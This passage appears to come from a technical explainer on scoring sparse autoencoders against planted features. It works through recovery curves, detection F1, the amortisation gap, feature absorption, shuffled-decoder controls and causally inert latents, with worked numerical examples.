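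0.6 + (3/4 × 0.107) + (1/4 × 0.293) = 0.754

This matches the example's MMCS. The area under the precision curve, where several latents may match one feature, is likewise the average over latents, 0.867. The area under the one-to-one recall curve is 0.647, equal to the GT-MCC. When there are as many latents as features, this area is always at least the GT-MCC, and it can be larger because the best set of pairs may change with the threshold.

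Which of two SAEs scores better can depend on the threshold, so a paper that reported only one number from the curve could truthfully name either as the better one. In the last table, the 256-latent SAEs with a penalty of 0.01 have a slightly higher median than those with a penalty of 0.001, so they would appear marginally better at a threshold of 0.58. At 0.90, they match no features, while the others match about 15. The 512-latent SAEs also have a lower median than the best 256-latent SAEs but match about seven times as many features at 0.95.

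When one curve lies above another at every threshold, the ranking doesn't depend on which threshold is chosen. Chen and colleagues drew curves like this for SAEs trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model with no planted features. They trained each type of SAE from three random starts and counted the latents in one run that had a close match in both of the others, for thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9. They counted only the latents with the strongest or most distinctive activations, since many latents hardly ever fire. TopK had the lowest agreement overall, and an SAE with an L1 penalty was more consistent than TopK at every threshold. The same kind of plot works for recovery of planted features, which is different from agreement between runs.

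### Splitting recall by frequency

A recovery curve still gives every planted feature the same weight, so it can hide poor recovery of rare features. Chen and colleagues planted 384 features in 100 dimensions, made half of them rarer than the other half, and varied how much rarer. They tested two versions of their method. The simpler version sets the same target firing rate for every latent, and its FRR dropped significantly once the rare features fired less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. The other version sets different target rates for different groups of latents, and it still learned a good portion of the rare features when they fired less than a tenth as often. If an SAE found all the common features and a fifth of the rare ones, its recall over both halves would be 60 per cent, the same as for an SAE that found 60 per cent of each.

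In their harder setting, where most of the SAEs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, Korznikov and colleagues draw the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the differences are even larger. Suppose an SAE found exactly the commonest 8 per cent and nothing else. Its recall would be 0.08, but those features account for about 55 per cent of all the feature firings in the data. Finding the commonest 43 per cent would cover almost 99 per cent of firings. An experimenter can report this share as a weighted recall:

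weighted recall(τ) = Σ pᵢ (over the features found at τ) / Σ pᵢ (over all features)

where pᵢ is the probability that feature i fires. The ordinary recall measures how much of the list of features the SAE has learned, and the weighted one measures how much of a typical input it has directions for. Neither can replace the other, and a separate recovery curve for each band of frequencies shows where they diverge.

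## Scoring when latents fire

Cosines, matchings and recovery curves use only the decoder directions, so they would stay the same even if every latent fired on the wrong inputs. To test the encoder, researchers treat each latent as a detector for one planted feature and count how often it is right.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with a planted feature and run the SAE on new inputs. The latent counts as on whenever its value zⱼ is above zero, and the generator's record shows whether the feature was on. An input is a true positive (TP) if both are on, a false positive (FP) if only the latent is on, and a false negative (FN) if only the feature is on. Then:

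detection precision = TP / (TP + FP)

detection recall = TP / (TP + FN)

detection F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature is active, and recall is the share of the feature's firings that occur when the latent is active. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is low if either is low. The benchmark reports the average of each score over all latents.

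The four-feature example needs an encoder before its latents can fire. Suppose each latent projects the input onto its own decoder direction, subtracts 0.5, and fires if the result is positive. Suppose also that each planted feature appears independently in one input in ten, always with strength 1. The projection onto w₂ is 0.8 when only e₁ is present and 0.6 when only e₂ is present. Both exceed 0.5, so w₂ fires for either feature. Out of 100 inputs, on average 19 contain e₁ or e₂ and 10 contain e₁, so the precision of w₂ as a detector of e₁ is 10/19.

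| Latent | Fires when | Closest feature | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | e₁ is on | e₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w₂ | e₁ or e₂ is on | e₁ | 0.53 | 1 | 0.69 |
| w₃ | e₃ or e₄ is on | e₃ and e₄ equally | 0.53 | 1 | 0.69 |
| w₄ | e₁ is on | e₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average F1 is 0.845, although the SAE has no separate detector for e₂, e₃ or e₄. The near-duplicate w₄ gets a perfect score because its slight tilt towards e₃ is too weak to overcome the offset.

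### Choices inside the score

Averaging over planted features instead of latents changes the result. Giving each feature its best detector yields one F1 of 1 and three of 0.69, an average of 0.767. Using the one-to-one pairing from GT-MCC lowers the average to 0.62, because it matches w₄ with e₃, which w₄ detects no better than chance. In the public benchmark, which has four planted features per latent, an average over features could not exceed 0.25 if features without a latent counted as zero. An average over latents avoids this limit, but 4,096 perfect detectors of the same feature would score 1.

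The score also depends on how latents are paired with features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with the feature that has the largest absolute cosine similarity with the latent's decoder direction. In a later audit, Chanin describes the score as matching each latent to its "best-correlated" feature, which could mean the feature whose activity is most similar to the latent's. But the audit takes the score from the benchmark, so "best-correlated" may only be a loose name for the cosine rule.

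In Chanin's shuffled-decoder control, the cosine rule would pair nearly every latent with a feature it does not detect, so F1 would drop sharply. The activity rule would leave F1 unchanged, because shuffling the decoder does not affect the encoder. The rules also differ for a latent that points along "dog" but fires only for golden retrievers. The cosine rule scores it as a dog detector with low recall, while the activity rule could score it as an excellent golden retriever detector. The activity rule also picks each latent's feature using the firing record, so a latent benefits from the best match among thousands of features.

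In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt use a third rule. They correlate each latent's values with each feature's true strengths, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the best one-to-one matching.

A cut-off of zero suits ReLU latents, which are exactly zero when off, but it doesn't suit every method. O'Neill and colleagues trained an iterative sparse-coding method with 16,896 directions on GPT-2 Small, a small language model. None of its values were exactly zero, so counting every non-zero value as firing would make every latent active on every input. Ignoring values below 0.00001 left about 19 active. Even for ReLU latents, a cut-off of zero counts a barely positive value the same as a strong one.

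Dead latents need a separate scoring rule, because a latent that never fires has a recall of 0 and a precision of 0/0. If 10 per cent of the latents are dead and the others have a mean F1 of 0.88, the overall mean is 0.79 when dead latents count as zero and 0.88 when the experimenter drops them. Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on how many inputs the experimenter checks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked a million inputs and found that many latents that appeared dead did fire, but very rarely. They attribute the poor scores of one SAE design at low L0 mostly to such latents.

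Chance is less of a problem for F1 than for cosines. If a latent fires at random on a share q of inputs and its feature fires on a share p, the latent's precision is p, its recall is q, and its F1 is 2pq/(p + q), which is 0.01 when both shares are 1 per cent. But the benchmark's most common features fire with a probability of up to 40 per cent, and a latent that always fires would have an F1 of 0.57 for a feature at 40 per cent.

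### Rare features

Accuracy, the share of inputs on which latent and feature agree, is a poor score for rare features. The lowest firing probability in the benchmark is 0.05 per cent, or 500 inputs in a million. Suppose a latent catches all 500 and also fires on 0.1 per cent of the other inputs. It then has about 1,000 false alarms:

accuracy = 999,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.999

precision = 500 / 1,500 ≈ 0.33

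F1 = 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5

Two out of three firings are wrong, yet the accuracy is almost perfect. A latent that never fired would have an even higher accuracy of 0.9995.

Balancing the test set hides the same problem. Chanin's synthetic probing tasks use up to 1,500 inputs with the feature on and 1,500 with it off. On a set of that size, the same latent would have about 1.5 false alarms and a precision of 0.999. Classifiers that could use 16 latents had accuracies above 0.99 on these tasks for almost every trained SAE, but detection F1 on the natural mix of inputs was noticeably below 1 for every SAE.

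### Scores without a cut-off

Two other scores don't require a cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a latent's value is higher on a random input with the feature than on a random input without it, counting ties as half. O'Neill and colleagues use the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely a latent's values follow the feature's true strengths.

The table compares three latents that detect a feature present on 500 of a million inputs, always with strength 1. Latent A fires on all 500, but also fires just as strongly on 1,000 inputs without the feature. Latent B fires on the same inputs as A, but its mistaken firings are a tenth as strong. Latent C fires on only 250 of the inputs with the feature and never fires without it.

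| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.9998 |
| Precision | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| AUC | 0.9995 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Correlation | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

A's false alarms barely lower its AUC because the false positive rate divides them by the 999,500 inputs without the feature. C's AUC drops more because C outputs zero on the 250 inputs it misses, so they tie with all the other inputs at zero. Computing AUC from the latent's value before the ReLU might show that C ranks every input correctly and that its offset is merely too low.

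Correlation treats B's weak false alarms as small errors, while F1 counts them in full. An experimenter could raise B's F1 from 0.5 to 1 by moving the cut-off from 0 to 0.5, which would do nothing for A. Correlation also ignores scale, so a latent that always returned half the true strength would still score 1. L1 penalties tend to shrink activations in this way. F1 ignores strengths altogether, so a latent that fired at the right moments with random strengths would also get a perfect F1. (When both signals are simply on or off, as for A and C, the Pearson correlation is the Matthews correlation coefficient, the other metric called MCC.)

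### SAEs against supervised probes

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs on their benchmark, with L0 from 15 to 45 and five random starts at each setting. The best detection F1, about 0.88, came from Matryoshka SAEs, which are also trained to reconstruct each input from only their first 128, 512 or 2,048 latents.

For comparison, they trained a logistic-regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common planted features. Each probe compares a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries with a cut-off. Unlike an SAE, it learns from examples labelled with whether the feature was on. The probes averaged an F1 of 0.974, with precision 0.980 and recall 0.968. Their average accuracy of 0.9998 and AUC of 0.9999 would suggest almost no errors.

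The probes have advantages in this comparison besides the labels. For each probe, the researchers tried 499 cut-offs on separate data and kept the one with the highest F1, while every SAE latent had to use zero. Part of the gap between 0.88 and 0.974 could therefore come from badly placed cut-offs, and an experimenter could measure how much by tuning one for each latent in the same way. The scores also cover different features, because the probes' score covers the 4,096 most common ones, while the SAE's covers whichever features its latents are closest to.

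All the SAE designs showed a trade-off as L0 increased, with recall rising and precision falling. A rough calculation shows how steep the trade-off can be. On a typical benchmark input, about 34 features are on with strengths of around 4.5, and two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.036. A latent that reads along its own feature's direction therefore picks up about 0.16 from each other active feature, with a random sign, and the typical total is about 0.93. When its own feature is on, it reads about 4.5, give or take 1. For a feature that fires on 1 per cent of inputs:

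| Cut-off | Recall | False alarms on other inputs | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.065% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.6% | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Lowering the cut-off from 3 to 2 catches a few more real firings but produces about 25 times as many false alarms. A good probe can do better than this by tilting its direction away from the most common features, which cause most of the interference.

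The same limit applies to TopK and similar designs. If L0 is 45 and only 34 features are on, at least 11 of the 45 active latents must be false alarms or duplicates. Without duplicates, the share of correct firings can't exceed 34/45, or 0.76. The true limit is lower, since some of the 34 active features usually have no latent in a dictionary of 4,096. In Chanin's audit, F1 fell steadily as L0 rose from 15 to 45 in four of the five designs. For Matryoshka SAEs, F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30.

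Weak firings are also hard to detect. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made each feature's strength vary more, F1 fell for every design because a weak firing looks much like interference from other features. (GT-MCC did not fall with it, so the two scores can point in opposite directions.)

### The amortisation gap

An SAE computes the strengths of all its latents in one pass. Sparse coding, an older method, takes much longer because it searches for the best sparse set of strengths separately for each input. Researchers call the SAE's method amortised inference because it trains a single encoder and reuses it for every input. The amortisation gap is how much worse the encoder's strengths are than the best ones a search could find. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states that closing this gap requires an encoder expressive enough and trained well enough to return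 the best strengths for every input.

O'Neill and colleagues proved that an ordinary SAE encoder can't be expressive enough when the N planted features outnumber the D dimensions and at least two can fire together. The proof considers N inputs, each containing exactly one feature, and an N-by-N table of each latent's pre-ReLU value on each input. Every value is a weighted sum of the input's D numbers, so the table's rank is at most D, meaning that at most D of its rows are linearly independent.

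For the encoder to be right, the diagonal of the table must contain the true strengths, and the other entries must be zero or negative so that the ReLU turns them off. A table of rank D can satisfy both conditions. But when features 1 and 2 fire together, their contributions to latent 1's reading add up, so the reading is correct only if feature 2 contributes exactly zero. The same holds for every pair, so all the off-diagonal entries must be zero. The table then has rank N, which is more than D, so the encoder can't exist.

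For example, suppose three planted features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a cosine of −0.5, and each latent reads along its own feature. If one feature fires with strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the encoder is exactly right. If features 1 and 2 both fire with strength 1, their latents each read 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half the correct value. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct these two readings, but the latent for a feature firing alone would then read 2 instead of 1.

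A search can correct the error by repeating the reading on the part of the input not yet reconstructed. The first pass reconstructs half of the input. Reading the other half adds 0.25 to each latent, and the next pass adds 0.125, so the strengths approach 1. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses this kind of repeated correction, known as explaining away, and reports ablations in which the correction contributes to feature recovery as superposition increases.

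Detection F1 would be 1 for the one-pass encoder in this example, because the right latents fire every time. The theorem is about recovering exact strengths for every possible sparse input. O'Neill and colleagues note that it does not contradict earlier proofs that a one-pass encoder can be right with high probability on random inputs. The benchmark's probes support this for detection, since each probe applies a cut-off to a weighted sum, and the same kind of rule determines whether a ReLU latent fires. If probes of this form reach 0.974, the one-pass form can't explain most of the gap between the SAEs and a perfect F1, at least for the most common features. Training a good encoder without labels is a separate problem.

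### Experiments with stronger encoders

O'Neill and colleagues compared encoders on data with 16 planted features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active on each input. In the simplest test, they trained the encoders directly on the true feature strengths, and one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units reached an average correlation about 0.1 higher than the SAE's. The gap was slightly wider in a larger test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active.

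The next experiment gave every method the true dictionary and trained only the encoder. The multilayer encoder again beat the SAE's encoder by nearly 10 per cent. The best result came from a search that started from the SAE's latents and adjusted their strengths for each input.

In the last test, the methods also had to learn the dictionary from 1,024 training inputs. Sparse coding recovered the strengths best, more than 10 per cent ahead of the SAE, the multilayer encoder and the search on the SAE's dictionary, which all scored about the same. Sparse coding and the multilayer encoder also learned directions about 10 per cent better than the SAE's.

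The signs of the strengths may account for part of sparse coding's advantage. Half of the planted strengths were negative, and a ReLU latent returns zero for those. In the 16-feature data, a ReLU latent that got every positive strength exactly right would have a correlation of only about 0.73 with its feature. Sparse coding allows negative strengths, so it doesn't have this limit. The comparison between the SAE and the multilayer encoder is cleaner, because O'Neill and colleagues define both with the same kind of output.

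In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, a follow-up that Klindt co-wrote, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) conclude that the main limit is instead the directions an SAE learns. They tested SAEs on combinations of features that had never fired together during training. They replaced a trained SAE's encoder with FISTA, a standard iterative search, but kept its dictionary, and this did not close the gap. With the true dictionary, the same search recovered the feature strengths almost perfectly at every scale they tried.

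A better search may still help if the SAE uses it during training, since the decoder learns from the strengths the encoder supplies. Choi and colleagues recovered nearly all the planted directions this way, though their method's penalty on similar directions may also have helped. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that dictionary learning with FISTA gave better directions than an SAE on small problems, but that both failed when the number of features was large.

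They also estimate when a single linear reading could be enough. With a million features and 100 active at a time, the formulas they cite give about 920 dimensions for a method that searches and about 20,000 for one that reads each feature linearly. A typical language model, with about 4,096 dimensions, falls in between. Both figures are rough because they assume the formulas' unknown constants equal 1. For the public benchmark, the same formulas give about 210 and 2,000 dimensions. The benchmark has 768, and linear probes still do well there, so the 2,000 figure seems too high for detecting common features.

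The gap can involve both which latents fire and how strongly they fire. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a trained encoder with a single-step version of orthogonal matching pursuit. Much like the encoder, this method picks all its latents at once, but it then recalculates their strengths to fit the input as closely as possible. On held-out inputs, the two chose about 82 per cent of the same latents. Recalculating the strengths reduced the relative reconstruction error by 0.024, but the method ran 2.6 times slower. Without planted features, the comparison doesn't show which was right when they chose different latents.

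A stronger encoder can also make recovery worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the benchmark's dimension from 256 to 1,536 but kept the same 16,384 features, so the features overlapped more in fewer dimensions. Most SAEs reconstructed the data less well as overlap increased. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, reconstructed it better, but their F1 and GT-MCC fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso interpret this as overfitting, in which the encoder uses accidental overlaps between directions to fit the input with the wrong latents.

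The two sets of results come from quite different data. O'Neill and colleagues planted two features per dimension in their main tests and five in the larger one, and their SAEs had enough latents for all of them. The benchmark's SAEs lack latents for three quarters of the planted features, so even a perfect search often can't choose the right combination. A flexible encoder can then lower the reconstruction error by combining latents that belong to other features. The setting with the most overlap also has only 256 dimensions, slightly more than the 210 that the rough formula requires for a search to work at all.

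## When decoder and encoder scores disagree

An SAE can do well on GT-MCC and badly on detection F1, or the reverse, because a latent's decoder and encoder can fail separately. Within one SAE, the latent with the most accurate decoder direction can be the least accurate at detecting its feature. Part of the reason is that the encoder detects a feature and the decoder reconstructs it, and the best direction for one is often not the best for the other.

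### A perfect detector can point away from its feature

An experimenter can score the encoder in the same way as the decoder, by taking the cosine between each encoder vector and a planted feature, only when the planted features don't overlap. This method is convenient because it doesn't require running the SAE on new inputs.

Suppose there are two planted features in two dimensions, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with cosine 0.6. A perfect encoder vector u for f₁ reads the strength of f₁ and picks up nothing from f₂:

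u · f₁ = 1 and u · f₂ = 0

The only solution is u = (1, −0.75), because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. Its length is 1.25, so its cosine with f₁ is 1/1.25 = 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees. The perfect detector for f₂ is (0, 1.25), whose cosine with f₂ is also 0.8. The decoder directions should be exactly f₁ and f₂, since the inputs are sums of those two vectors. An ideal SAE therefore has decoder cosines of 1 and encoder cosines of 0.8, so its encoder would fall below a recovery threshold of 0.9.

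An encoder vector pointing along f₁ can be a worse detector of f₁ than one pointing elsewhere. Suppose f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8), each feature fires independently on one input in ten, always with strength 1, and the latent has an offset of −0.5. With the encoder vector (1, 0), the dot product is 0.6 when only f₂ is present, so the latent fires for either feature and has an F1 score of 0.69. The vector (1, −0.75) gives an F1 score of 1, but ranking by cosine with f₁ would place it below (1, 0). A more negative offset would fix (1, 0) here, but not if strengths varied from 0.5 to 2, because the dot product would be 1.2 for f₂ alone at strength 2 and only 0.5 for f₁ alone at strength 0.5.

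If two features have cosine ρ, the perfect detector for one is perpendicular to the other and has cosine √(1 − ρ²) with its own feature. In the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the typical nearest-neighbour overlap is ρ = 0.15, which gives a cosine of 0.99, so one neighbour hardly matters. But a latent in that benchmark has thousands of neighbours, and in 768 dimensions it can't be perpendicular to all of them.

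*Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an SAE design for parent-child features, derives the same tilt from the training loss. At convergence, the child's encoder vector is approximately its decoder direction minus k times the parent's decoder direction, where k is the overlap between the two directions. If f₁ is the parent and f₂ is the child, this gives (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8), which points the same way as the perfect detector for f₂. *Tree SAE* concludes that the child's encoder vector is a poor estimate of the child's true direction.

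Decoder cosines also can't show which latent is affected by an overlap. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) points out that overlap between two decoder directions is symmetric, whereas the coupling between encoder and decoder is not. Suppose the SAE above used (1, 0) to detect f₁ and (0, 1.25) to detect f₂. Whenever f₂ fires, it adds 0.6 of its strength to the first latent's reading, but f₁ adds nothing to the second latent's. The decoder cosine is 0.6 in both directions, so the firing record is needed to see that only the first latent is affected.

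### Absorption

Absorption makes the two scores disagree within a pair of latents. For example, a parent feature, such as "dog", fires on 100 inputs, and a child feature, such as "golden retriever", fires on 40 of them. Both fire with strength 1, and their directions p and c are perpendicular. In an SAE with absorption, the parent's latent fires only on the 60 inputs without the child. On the other 40, the child's latent fires alone and adds both directions, so its decoder direction is (p + c)/√2.

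| Latent | Fires on | Decoder cosine with its feature | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 60 inputs without the child | 1.00 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Child | 40 inputs with both | 0.707 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The parent latent has a perfect direction but misses 40 per cent of its inputs, while the child latent fires on exactly the right inputs but points halfway between two features. The parent therefore ranks first by cosine and the child first by F1. The averages, 0.854 for cosine and 0.875 for F1, look good but don't show that each latent is faulty in a different way.

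The parent's encoder vector in this pattern is p − c, which gives an activation of 1 when the parent fires alone and 0 when both fire. The child's is √2 c, which gives 0 and √2 in the same two cases. This dictionary reconstructs all 100 inputs exactly with one active latent each, whereas a correct dictionary needs 1.4 on average, so training favours absorption. If the child fired at half the parent's strength, the parent latent's activation would be 0.5 instead of 0. The parent latent would then count as firing, even though the child latent still carried part of the parent's contribution.

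The child latent's F1 can depend on the rule used to pair latents with planted features. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) models absorption with a parent feature whose strength on the shared inputs is a fixed r times the child's. The combined direction then has cosine 1/√(1 + r²) with the child and r/√(1 + r²) with the parent. At r = 1 these are equal, as in the table. At r = 2 they are 0.447 and 0.894, so a rule that pairs each latent with its closest planted feature would score the child latent as a detector of the parent. Its F1 would then be 0.57, because it fires on only 40 of the parent's 100 inputs. Scored against the child, its F1 would be 1, because it fires on exactly the child's inputs.

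The same paper also models feature splitting, in which several latents share one decoder direction and divide its inputs among them. If two latents pointed along p and fired on 60 and 40 of the parent's inputs, both would have a cosine of 1, but their F1 scores would be 0.75 and 0.57. The firing pattern is the same as in the absorption example, so only the decoder directions distinguish a split parent feature from one that a child has partly absorbed.

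Toy experiments can produce absorption by changing only which features fire together. *toy models of feature absorption in saes*, a LessWrong post, first trained an SAE on features that fired independently. The SAE learned one latent per feature, with correct decoder directions and an encoder that separated the features perfectly. The experimenters then made feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, without changing how often feature 1 fired overall. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports the resulting pattern, which matches the worked example. Latent 0 kept the right decoder direction but fired only when feature 0 appeared without feature 1, and latent 1 detected feature 1 but had a decoder direction that combined both features.

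*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found the same thing in a larger hierarchy. In an ordinary SAE, the parent latent was inactive whenever one of its children fired, and the decoder directions of parents and children were very similar. The parent latent in a Matryoshka SAE stayed active whichever child fired.

Real SAEs are messier than this example. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) studied latents that detect the first letter of a word. Other latents often take over the letter's direction on particular words, but these absorbing latents were almost never children of the letter latent. In 99.99 per cent of cases, neither latent's concept contained the other's. Each absorbing latent also took over only about 1 per cent of the words that the letter latent missed. A search for one child with a tilted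 decoder could therefore find nothing, even when the parent's recall was low.

Low recall alone doesn't prove absorption either. In the same study, the absorption rate had a correlation of only 0.15 with the plain miss rate, but 0.95 with the share of words that the letter latent missed while another latent linked to that letter fired. The letter latent also missed 84 Indonesian verbs with the prefix ber-, but only one was a case of absorption. The language model encoded the first letter of these verbs weakly, so there was little for any latent to detect.

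### Shuffling the decoder

The shuffled-decoder control that Chanin built produces a more extreme disagreement. It leaves GT-MCC, MMCS and the recovery curve unchanged but ruins the SAE.

Suppose a perfect SAE for four perpendicular features has its decoder directions shifted by one place, so that the latent for e₁ adds e₂, the latent for e₂ adds e₃, and so on, with the latent for e₄ adding e₁. It then reconstructs the input (2, 0, 1, 0) as (0, 2, 0, 1). The squared error is 10, whereas returning zero would give an error of 5. GT-MCC is still 1. If each feature fires independently on one input in ten, detection F1 under the cosine pairing rule falls from 1 to 0.1, which is chance level.

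Chanin also applied the shuffle to the public SAE for Gemma-2-2B and ran the same six benchmarks used for the random control. Each score below is the mean of three runs.

| Benchmark | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 |

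The first three benchmarks use only the latents' activations, so they can't detect a ruined decoder, which is the opposite of GT-MCC's limitation. The other three measure the effect of editing latents, and these edits pass through the decoder. On RAVEL, the shuffled SAE scored the same as a random one (0.291). The drop in TPP is less convincing, because the trained SAE's score varied by about 0.03 between runs.

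This leaves researchers with few ways to check the decoder on a real language model. The audit recommends against using SCR and TPP because they failed other tests. For example, their scores tended to get worse as an SAE trained. RAVEL's main score was stable and improved with training, but the standard version of the benchmark runs only on Gemma-2-2B.

With planted features, an experimenter can catch a shuffled decoder by fixing one pairing of latents with features and computing both F1 and cosine on it. Taking the lower of each latent's two scores then prevents a good score on one side from hiding a failure on the other. The lower scores are 0.75 and 0.707 in the absorption example and all 0.1 in the shuffled SAE.

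### Different best values of L0

The disagreement also affects how researchers tune an SAE. In Chanin's audit, detection F1 fell in most designs as L0 rose from 15 to 45, but GT-MCC rose slowly or levelled off.

Choosing L0 by F1 would give 15 for most designs, while choosing by GT-MCC would often give a value near 45. Because 15 was the lowest L0 tested, F1 may peak below it for those designs. The right L0 for an SAE of this width is below the planted data's 34, and GT-MCC is a poor guide to when L0 is too high.

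Decoder and encoder scores can disagree when a latent fires on inputs that don't contain its feature. Suppose a latent's decoder direction matches its feature exactly, and the latent fires on all 100 inputs that contain the feature and on 100 others. Its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67, but its cosine similarity is still 1. In training, the extra firings also change the decoder direction, but the change is probably limited because they come from many different features whose effects partly cancel.

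Sparse probing agreed better with GT-MCC than with F1, although it uses only the encoder. Chanin compared the scores using rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the SAEs in the same order and −1 when they put them in opposite orders. For probes that used 16 latents to detect combinations of features the SAEs had room for, the correlation was 0.87 with GT-MCC and 0.51 with F1. For single features, the correlations were 0.49 and −0.22. The probe learns its own cut-off for each latent, so latents that fire too often lower its score only slightly.

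The audit counted a benchmark as valid if it tracked either ground-truth score. This rule is lenient because a benchmark could pass while being insensitive to latents that fire at the wrong times. None of the benchmarks tracked F1 reliably, and Chanin suggests looking for one that does.

### Matched latents that never fire

GT-MCC and F1 don't measure whether a latent affects a model's output. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this in a toy network by switching latents off and on. The network learned the feature directions itself, whereas researchers chose them in the earlier experiments. It was trained to compress 32 input numbers into 8 dimensions and then rebuild them. Each input number was zero 95 per cent of the time, and the loss gave later numbers less weight. The network dropped the 10 least important numbers and assigned a direction to each of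 the other 22, which Bal could read from its weights.

Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's 8-dimensional activations and matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the highest absolute cosine similarity. One SAE kept 4 latents per input and recovered all 22 features at a threshold of 0.90. A second, deliberately weak SAE kept 13 latents per input, although on average only 1.6 of the 32 input numbers are non-zero. It recovered 11 per cent of the features.

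To test a match between a feature and a latent, Bal presented inputs containing only that feature, set the latent to zero, and passed the reconstruction through the rest of the network. The score, ablation specificity, is the drop in the feature's own output divided by the average change in the other outputs. The median was 169 for the good SAE and exactly 0 for the weak one. Across both SAEs, the correlation between a match's cosine and the logarithm of its specificity was 0.657, so matches with higher cosines tended to have more specific effects.

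In the weak SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents were causally inert. They never fired in 500 inputs containing their feature, so switching them off changed nothing. The good SAE had 2 inert matches out of 22, both with cosines above 0.9999.

The paper's abstract describes the matches behind the figure of 17 out of 22 as having passed the 0.90 threshold, but its detailed results identify only one that did, at 0.92. The others were the closest latents available, which means little in 8 dimensions. By the formula for chance levels, the best of 128 random directions has a typical absolute cosine of 0.83 with a given feature and exceeds 0.90 about 11 per cent of the time. The weak SAE's recovery rate was therefore about what random directions would achieve, so it isn't surprising that most of its matches had no effect.

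The result also changed when Bal retrained the SAEs with stricter controls on numerical randomness. The weak SAE now recovered 18 of the 22 features, 3 of them inert, while the good SAE again had 2 inert matches. Among the matches that fired, the correlation between cosine and specificity was 0.86 for the good SAE and 0.47 for the weak one. Bal says the rerun preserved the qualitative finding, which is fair in that inert matches appeared again. But the number of features the weak SAE recovered rose from about 2 to 18, so neither run gives a dependable rate for this kind of SAE.

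The inert matches had near-perfect cosines because the toy network had stored some features in opposite directions. Features 1 and 8, for example, had a cosine of −0.9998. The SAE learned one latent for that pair, and the absolute cosine counted it as a match for both features. But the latent fired for feature 1 on every input and never for feature 8, because a ReLU passes only positive values. Five such pairs accounted for all five inert matches in the rerun.

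Signed cosines would have exposed all of these failures without intervention, and one-to-one matching would have stopped the latent from counting twice. Bal avoided one-to-one matching so that such collisions would be visible. The cases are therefore a strong argument against combining absolute cosines with free matching, but a weaker one against decoder scores in general.

Bal also found that researchers could use some inert latents to steer the network. Although the shared latent was useless for detecting feature 8, forcing it to a negative value raised feature 8's output about 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. The SAE could never produce that negative value itself, so this result shows that the decoder direction is accurate, but not what the encoder has learned.

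This is a small preprint by one independent researcher, with 22 features and one trained SAE per setting in the rerun. The tests presented features one at a time, so they didn't cover interference between features. The code is public and the geometric explanation is easy to check, so the claim that some perfectly aligned latents never fire is well supported. How common they are in large SAEs is unknown. In a trial on GPT-2 Small with 83 hand-written concepts, only 7 reached a lowered threshold of 0.5, and 1 of those was inert.

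### Matching two SAEs on each side separately

Without planted features, researchers can still check whether the encoders and decoders of two SAEs give the same matching between their latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors from a language model and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder and once on the decoder cosine similarities, then counted how often both matchings paired a latent with the same reference latent.

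Comparing the encoders of two SAEs makes more sense than comparing an encoder with a planted direction. If the SAEs have learned the same features, their encoders should tilt away from the same neighbouring features, so the tilt doesn't lower the cosine between them.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The stricter count also requires both cosines to exceed 0.7.

| Training vectors | Both matchings agree | Agree, with both cosines above 0.7 |
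|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

At 5 million vectors, two thirds of the latents had the same counterpart in the encoder and decoder matchings, but the average cosine between matched decoder directions was only 0.454, an angle of 63 degrees. The two matchings agree even though neither the encoder nor the decoder directions are close, because matching only pairs each latent with the best available partner, and the alternatives are much worse. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of thousands of random directions typically has a cosine below 0.1, so a partner with a cosine of 0.45 is easy to distinguish on both the encoder and decoder sides.

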